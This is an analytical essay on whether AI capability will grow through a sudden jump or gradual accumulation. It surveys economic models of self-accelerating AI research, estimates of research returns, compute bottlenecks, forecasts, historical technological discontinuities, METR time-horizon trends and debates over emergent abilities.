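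Dividing up reasoning among agents can make it worse. An agent that works only from another agent's summary can't recover what the summary left out, whereas a single agent has all the information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument mathematically, and finds that single agents match or beat teams on questions that take several linked steps when both use the same number of thinking tokens.

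The comparison most relevant to current systems is in programming. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's models build whole programs from a description, with one agent either working alone or able to hand parts of the job to helpers running the same model. On 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks, helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average. Helpers made a larger difference on sixteen hard tasks, but their advantage shrank with each new model.

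| Model, oldest first | Tests passed by one agent | Gain from helpers | Gain from one extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | −1.5 points |

The extra instruction was for a single agent to try out the original program thoroughly before copying it and to check every behaviour before finishing. For the oldest model, that one sentence produced most of the improvement that helpers had given. The agent's main weakness had been that it stopped checking too early, and the newest model largely fixed this on its own. When Lyu and colleagues made agents work for many hours, using helpers sometimes gave better results at equal cost. Much of that benefit came from starting with an empty memory, and a single agent got it too when the researchers restarted it.

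Teams of AI agents look strongest at open-ended search. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, gave copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a physics problem. Some exotic electron states survive only near absolute zero because it takes little energy to disturb them. The agents could adjust 756 numbers in a mathematical model of a material to raise that energy, and a separate program rejected invalid results. Six agents working alone raised it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2, while the strongest swarm, whose members shared a message board, raised it by a factor of 10.8. From a second starting point, the strongest swarm reached 16.3, while three of the isolated agents found nothing valid and the best of the other isolated agents reached 11.5.

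In a swarm of 18, one agent found a gain of 1.3 by changing the strength of the electron waves. Another reached 2.4 by also making carefully chosen changes to their phase. A third combined ideas from six agents and reached 10.6. Large gains required both kinds of change at once. Swarm members made both in 45 per cent of their trials, and isolated agents in fewer than 1 per cent. Each swarm member used fewer tokens than an isolated agent, but the whole swarm may well have used more. Still, extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the result on the first problem, where even the best of six separate tries fell far short.

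The members of that swarm had the same abilities and no assigned roles. They differed only in what each had happened to discover, and the swarm did well because they could build on one another's discoveries. This result is close to Hanson's picture of progress and gives less support to Drexler's, which needs specialized parts.

### What either answer would mean

If teams regularly beat single agents at equal cost, general ability could grow through better organisation, without any new training. If single agents keep learning whatever teams are good at, as Lyu and colleagues' table suggests for programming, general ability will continue to come mainly from training, and whoever trains the best model will lead at many things at once. That would support the threshold account's claim that it matters who gets there first, but it would not show that general intelligence arrives suddenly, because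 a training method can improve smoothly.

The experiments support a weaker version of accumulation, in which many general systems together achieve what none of them would alone. Superhuman ability could therefore build up from parts, provided the parts are already general. The experiments don't support the strongest version, in which narrow systems become general when there are enough of them, because every successful team consisted of general models.

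Uneven ability also makes the arrival of human-level intelligence hard to date. Genewein and colleagues call a system "human-level" if it matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. By that standard, the imaginary machine with ten modules reaches human level in the sixth year. Someone who requires every module to be human-level would choose the tenth year, and someone who requires only one would choose the first, though all three could agree about every test result. Rosenbloom defines human level separately for acting well now, for learning over a lifetime and for the full range of human abilities, so a machine could reach one level years before another.

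A machine that can do hard things may still fail at easy ones. In *CFAgentBench*, the jobs that people finish fastest were the hardest for the three agents tested, and no agent did any of those jobs correctly in all five attempts.

The human side of the comparison also changes, because people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for help. The 2010 limit in Genewein and colleagues' test rules this out.

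## Does AI research speed itself up enough to cause a jump?

AI systems write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms, and some of what they find goes into the next generation of AI systems. Good assumed that a loop like this would end in an explosion, while Hanson expected each improvement to be harder to find than the last. Economists have since expressed the disagreement as a number they can try to measure.

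### The returns parameter

They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, it takes this form:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or the useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Like Bostrom's formula, the model divides effort by difficulty. In the equations behind Solomonoff's infinity point, β was in effect zero.

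While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Whenever the software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with c · A, where c is the stock of computing power, gives

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

The returns parameter r is λ divided by β. If r is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if r is below 1, each improvement lowers the growth rate.

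In other words, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r before machines take over the research. If software has been improving at a steady rate, E^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

### Two cases

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If those two doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern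 continues, infinitely many doublings take a total of eight months. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give the general rule. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes one month, the two cases look like this:

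| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 89% | 135% |
| Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 4 months | 10 months |
| Time for 12 doublings (4,096-fold) | 7 months | 8 years |
| Time for endless doublings | 9 months | No limit |

At r = 1.2, the total time is finite because each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, as in the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on. Even the scenario in which progress fizzles out begins quickly, with a 32-fold gain in ten months. Forethought compares that gain to a year of recent progress from software, hardware and spending combined, except that it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

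Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions amount to using λ = 0.3 instead of 1 in the rule, because parallel work overlaps and research needs computing power as well as thought. Each doubling then takes 3 per cent less time than the last at r = 1.2 and 9 per cent more at r = 0.7. At r = 1.2, the infinite series of doublings takes about two and a half years instead of nine months, so an r slightly above 1 may not feel like an explosion at first.

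### Yudkowsky's version of the question

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had asked for a calculation of this kind. He called the central quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking power a mind gains by spending its thinking power on improving itself. He sketched three possibilities using his comparison with a nuclear pile:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing, so a machine that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one.
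- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (k far above 1).** A machine improves its own software or gets hold of more computers, and each gain quickly pays for a larger one.

About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in the Chicago pile came out late, when short-lived products of fission decayed, and the chain reaction could not grow without them. It therefore doubled only every two minutes. With the same k from prompt neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI research, better software is like a prompt neutron because a company can install it on chips it already owns, while new chip factories are like delayed neutrons. Researchers use models with a fixed stock of chips to test whether better software alone is enough to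 cause a jump.

Yudkowsky would object to estimating the answer from the history of software, for the same reason he gave Hanson in 2008. That history shows what happens when more people work on a problem, which may understate what happens when the researchers themselves improve. He relied on evolution instead, arguing that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans had not taken ten times as long as the step before it. Evolution differs enough from software engineering that this evidence is hard to convert into a value of r.

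### Estimates of r

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 |
| The whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |

Stockfish has the best data. Its developers measure how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent computing time. It measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could well be above 1.

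For the other four kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people publishing in the field, so each estimate depends on a single data point. None is significantly above 1. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess because the data are good, while Forethought gives more to computer vision because it is closer to modern AI. But the vision figure measures how much compute it takes to train a system, whereas the loop in the model depends on how much it takes to run one.

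Davidson and Houlden started from the vision estimate and adjusted it to fit the situation they cared about.

1. More efficient training also makes AI more capable, so they doubled 1.4 to 2.8.
2. Better prompting, tools and fine-tuning add further gains, which raised it to about 4.
3. The number of chips for experiments would stop growing, which lowered it to about 3.
4. Researchers would lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware, which lowered it to about 1.7.
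5. Returns would worsen as software approached its limits, which left 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden put the plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6 and the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 per cent, though they describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The first adjustment raises the median above 1. Without it, the same steps give about 0.6. They based this adjustment on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, which they used to guess how many extra copies of an AI would be worth as much as one improvement in its ability.

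Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, concluded that the evidence for r above 1 was suggestive but highly uncertain, and that targeted experiments would help more than any reanalysis of the existing data.

### Whether computing power caps the process

Researchers need chips to test new ideas. If a million AI researchers share the chips that a thousand people used before, most of them may spend their time waiting.

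Whether this stops an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies can replace computing power with research labour. When it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips, and the condition for an explosion is still r greater than 1. When it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

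Whitfill and Wu used data from 2014 to 2024 on staff, wages, chips and prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. They got 2.58 in one specification and −0.10 in another. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and computing power are useful only in fixed proportions.

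The two results differ because the specifications measure computing power in different units. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. One specification counts raw operations, which became much cheaper relative to salaries. Companies bought so many more of them that computing's share of spending still rose, which suggests that computing is a good substitute for researchers. The other specification counts experiments close to the size of a company's largest models. These models grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than salaries. Computing's share of spending rose even as it became more expensive, which suggests that companies can't easily replace it with more researchers.

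The data can't show which unit is right, and they are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments almost constant by assumption. According to a later Epoch AI estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10 per cent into final training runs. It would do no harm if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the error could badly distort the second result.

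The underlying dispute is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power, and Forethought suggests that AI systems doing research could do the same, catch bugs before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu reply that the same algorithms make the largest models more powerful too, so the number of experiments near the frontier doesn't rise. To raise the limit that computing power puts on progress, AI systems would have to extrapolate from small tests better than people do, and keep getting better at it.

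The benefits of better algorithms may also depend on growing computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If developers find improvements mainly by moving to larger scales, the gains would shrink when the number of chips stopped growing.

Training time is a less serious obstacle. A large model can take months to train, which would slow a loop that needed a new model at every step. But developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

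### When AI does only part of the research

Most of these calculations start by assuming that AI can already do all AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption and challenges the idea that enough weaker researchers can replace a strong one. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

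Tadepalli treats research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a growing share. Capability is that share, and efficiency is how much work a chip can do on the tasks AI has taken over. The remaining human tasks limit research output, but only partly, because people can move to them and because more of one kind of work partly makes up for less of another. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses, automating half the tasks could raise research output at most sixfold, and automating 90 per cent could raise it about 370-fold, however cheap AI labour became. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the limits would be twofold and tenfold.

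Capability and efficiency each have their own returns parameter, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). The capability estimate rests mainly on a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that the length of task AI completes half the time doubles every four to seven months. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

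The model leaves out the chips that experiments and training need, so the true odds of an explosion could be lower. Its advantage is that it allows an explosion to start before AI has taken over every research task. Companies can already measure how fast AI is taking over these tasks, but nobody can yet measure what happens after full automation.

### How much AI research AI already does

Most figures on this come from the AI companies, which have an interest in the subject and count different things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the main ones:

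- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, according to the document that accompanied its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026.
- Anthropic also compared research decisions by people and by Claude. Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.
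- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Outside estimates are more modest. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such estimates can be wrong. In an earlier METR experiment, in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed they had worked faster. AI now often beats people on well-defined optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours to work, but it solved few complex debugging problems in the companies' own tests.

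Cunningham and colleagues used these figures to estimate how strongly improvements in AI speed up further improvements. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that a 15 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about one point to a model's score. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes r about 1, so that gain takes 15 per cent more research effort. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by 15 per cent to produce the next one.

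Claude's score rose by 16 points between February 2025, when Anthropic released its Claude Code tool, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over the same period, it grew by about 9 per cent for each point. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, each improvement would then set off a little under 0.6 of another, which is below the critical value of 1. This estimate is close to the measurement that anyone who expects a threshold should want, because it shows how near the process is to sustaining itself.

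This estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is almost certainly too high, and with a twofold gain the result drops below 0.3. But they took their figure for software progress from a 2024 study, and a newer figure, which covers every kind of software improvement, is tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, that would double r and raise the result to about 1.2. The calculation can therefore put AI on either side of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 but was getting stronger.

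They ask the companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and how much computing power they use to train new models. The most informative test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper one would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

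### The forecasts

Opinion has moved towards expecting faster progress, although nobody has established the value of r. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and forecasters with strong records for the chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the forecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

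In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A large part of his reason for changing his mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

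AI progress in mathematics is good evidence about the kinds of AI research where a computer can check the result, as it can check a proof or time an algorithm, but weaker evidence about the rest. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which improves algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful across the economy. They think narrow ability is more likely to accelerate in the near term, and progress on tasks with no quick check could then lag far behind. Patel's forecast for AI researchers is therefore better supported than his forecast for every field.

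Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the paper behind Epoch AI's estimates of r, has been one of the best-known sceptics. In April 2025, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected full automation in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. His views were still far from Patel's, but he now saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

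### A fast takeoff without a jump

Every curve in the model is smooth. At r = 1.2, a first doubling of 30 days leads to doublings of 27, 24 and 21 days. The next doubling time can be predicted from the first few, and Forethought stresses that its argument needs no discontinuous jump in ability. An exponential curve fitted to the earlier data would badly underestimate later growth, but only because the growth rate had been rising all along.

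A break in progress is most likely when AI takes over AI research. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900, but they expect software to improve only about eight times as fast (with a range of 2 to 32), because the supply of chips for experiments would stay the same. If software had been doubling every three months, it would now double every 11 days. If the switch were sudden, the rate of progress would rise abruptly, but AI's abilities would still grow continuously. Someone who checked once a year might still call it a jump, since Davidson and Houlden think it about 60 per cent likely that more than three years of ordinary AI progress would then happen in one year.

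In practice, companies automate research one task at a time, so the growth curve bends over months or years. A discontinuity would need something that r does not describe, such as a single missing ability without which most of the automated research is useless.

Acceleration would not last for ever either. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls as software nears the limit of what a chip can do. They place that limit between a million-fold and ten-million-billion-fold beyond the first AI that can do all AI research. They give about a 20 per cent chance that ten years of progress would fit into one year, and roughly the same chance that progress would be faster than in the AI 2027 scenario. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth at some unknown point, producing an S-shaped curve, and suggest that society may face a series of large changes instead of one.

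### One machine or a whole industry

In the equation, E is the total research effort, which could come from one machine or from thousands of specialised systems at many companies, so long as their improvements spread. As in Solomonoff's equations, there is no critical mass, so a small company's loop could accelerate too, though later.

AI is also likely to improve some parts of its own software much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes. If each takes half the computing and AI nearly eliminates one of those halves, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress spurts and then stalls until AI starts to improve the other process. A series of such spurts, each in a different part of the software, would look much more like gradual accumulation than runaway self-improvement.

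The loop can also run through the economy. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these produce better AI. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add together, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. For example, if the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops totaled 0.5, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would. The economic loops would make acceleration possible but slower, because factories take years to build. In 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu similarly expected the economy to double every year or two without any intelligence explosion.

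Even if progress is smooth and many groups contribute to it, one company could still end up far ahead. Suppose two companies both have r = 1.2 and λ = 1, their first doubling takes a month, and one starts a month before the other. When the follower starts, the leader's software is twice as good. By the time the leader has improved its software 4,096-fold, it is almost nine times as good as the follower's. At r = 0.7, the leader's advantage would shrink with every doubling. The value of r therefore affects who ends up ahead as well as the speed of progress, unless rivals can copy the leader's improvements faster than the leader can make new ones.

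## What the record of past technologies and of AI itself shows about jumps

The models of self-accelerating AI research disagree about how steep progress will get, but all their curves are smooth. Real technologies sometimes improve in sudden jumps. To find out how often, AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for forecasts about AI, offered the public money for examples in 2015. Discover reported that anyone could email a paragraph about a case, ideally with "at least one time series" to support it.

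### Ten large jumps in 37 trends

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, depending on its shape, and calculated how many years ahead of it the record came. They counted a record ten or more years ahead as a discontinuity. Grace then judged whether the earlier data were clear enough to put the record outside any plausible extension of the trend, and called the discontinuities that passed this test "robust".

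Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. On these round figures, an exponential trend would have taken another 5,600 years to reach that level, and a linear trend about three million. The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend one expected, but this was a jump on either trend.

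Ten events produced robust jumps that put a trend more than a hundred years ahead. They included the Egyptian pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the first intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. Five more events produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 seemed to put a trend at least ten years ahead, but the earlier data were too uneven to be sure.

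Thirty-two per cent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. Such jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of data, and they accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because many trends got onto the list when somebody suspected a jump in them. Grace treats the 32 per cent as an upper bound at best. The choice of measure matters too. Sixteen features of products, such as the size of ships and the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 jumps each, ragged ones included, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. One determined engineer can build an absurdly large ship, but it is much harder for one person to make a whole industry jump. General ability in AI looks more like the second group. (Missing records push the other way, since data from before 1800 are so sparse that some jumps may have gone unnoticed.)

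### How smooth parts produced a jump

Until 1919, the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not compete with ships until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright brothers' plane reached about 30 miles an hour, so with enough range it would have been ahead of the ocean liners by only six years of progress. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, their plane averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Speed and range had both improved step by step, but the crossing record jumped because planes had lacked the range to set it earlier.

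Missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one with that range was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have forecast this.

In these cases range was the limiting factor, and gradual improvement led to a real jump. To get warning of such a jump in AI, forecasters should track whichever necessary ability is furthest behind, such as learning on the job.

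Nuclear weapons fit the threshold account better. Grace lists four features that may explain the jump: a new source of energy, a sharp increase in spending (the Manhattan Project cost about 23 billion dollars in 2018 money), a discovery that came only after the weapon was already well worth building, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. AI shares the increase in spending and, if its returns to research are high enough, the chain reaction. It lacks the late discovery, because companies have sold weaker versions for years, which is why Christiano expected no jump. The jump in nuclear weapons did not clearly extend to cost, since AI Impacts could not establish that they were any cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same blast, though its estimates were very uncertain.

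The study also includes a trend that pointed to a singularity. The Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date, in this case in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an ordinary trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. Ships did not keep growing along that curve. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

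Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose from about 30 degrees above absolute zero to over 90 in 1987 and reached about 125 the following year. Grace had not checked this pattern carefully, but if it holds, a jump in AI would give reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

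The study found no jump in AI. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead. These are only two trends, though, and the study came out before the language models that matter most now.

### Task lengths and the capability index

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

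For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of 196 days from GPT-2 onwards. Epoch AI estimates that growth sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024, which would shorten the doubling time to 140 days.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none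 of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend holds up under some checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that moved through the easier range would seem to jump on METR's chart without any unusual gain in ability.

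Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break in the trend on four measures: METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a machine-learning test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and scored them on how well they predicted later results. On the first three, two lines fitted best overall, one for older language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data on the older models.

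OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index rose by about 6 points a year along the older trend and by 14 along the new one. The new trend starts at 137.3, when the old one had reached about 132.6, and the 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. This is the clearest candidate for a jump in the index, but AI Impacts would have required ten years of progress to count it as one. The faster pace has mattered far more than the gap, since it adds about 8 extra points every year.

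The change of pace may be exaggerated. The older trend line begins with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which no other model beat on the index for almost a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run. Starting from such an exceptional model makes the trend look slower. GPT-4 may have been a jump too, but an analysis that begins with it can't show that.

Since September 2024, a single straight line has fitted the scores of the leading public models well. In June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, the line was at 162.0. By mid-August the line had risen to 164.5 and no model had beaten the record, but the shortfall was within the normal scatter.

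The pattern is different inside Anthropic, where METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Its main result, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

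Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step when Claude Mythos appeared and an unchanged pace otherwise, but that the newer unreleased models have kept improving too fast for that reading. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

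The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that all such measures mislead because real work is messier than test tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could do with 80 per cent reliability inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extending METR's chart would predict. If Naam is right, much of the acceleration is limited to work that a computer can check.

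The lack of a large jump on either measure only weakly favours the accumulation account. Fermi's neutron counts rose smoothly until the pile went critical, so a faster but steady trend is also consistent with a threshold that AI has not yet reached.

### Pass marks and "emergent" abilities

Some sudden gains come from how a test is scored. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did well. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they had about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), then improved sharply, as if they had crossed a threshold. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

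Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If only exact answers earn marks, a sum with one wrong digit scores zero, so a model that steadily gets more digits right can score almost nothing for a long time and then improve quickly. Steady gains in reliability on single steps can likewise produce a sudden improvement on a long task. When the researchers rescored arithmetic answers by how many edits it would take to correct them, the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

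Some jumps in ability appear even under scoring rules that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a particular value, and then began to improve. So a smooth improvement in training can produce a real threshold in a particular skill. Such a threshold is much less than a runaway, because the model's other abilities need not change abruptly with it.

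The same effect can make a whole test look sudden. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a standard formula from exam research:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones. If a is 3 and ability rises by one unit a year, the chance of a correct answer is 0.2 per cent two years before ability matches the question's difficulty, 5 per cent one year before, 50 per cent when they match, and 95 per cent one year after. If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, the score on the whole test follows the same path. The score rises much more gradually on a test that mixes easy and hard questions.

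### From under 1 per cent to 100 in eight months

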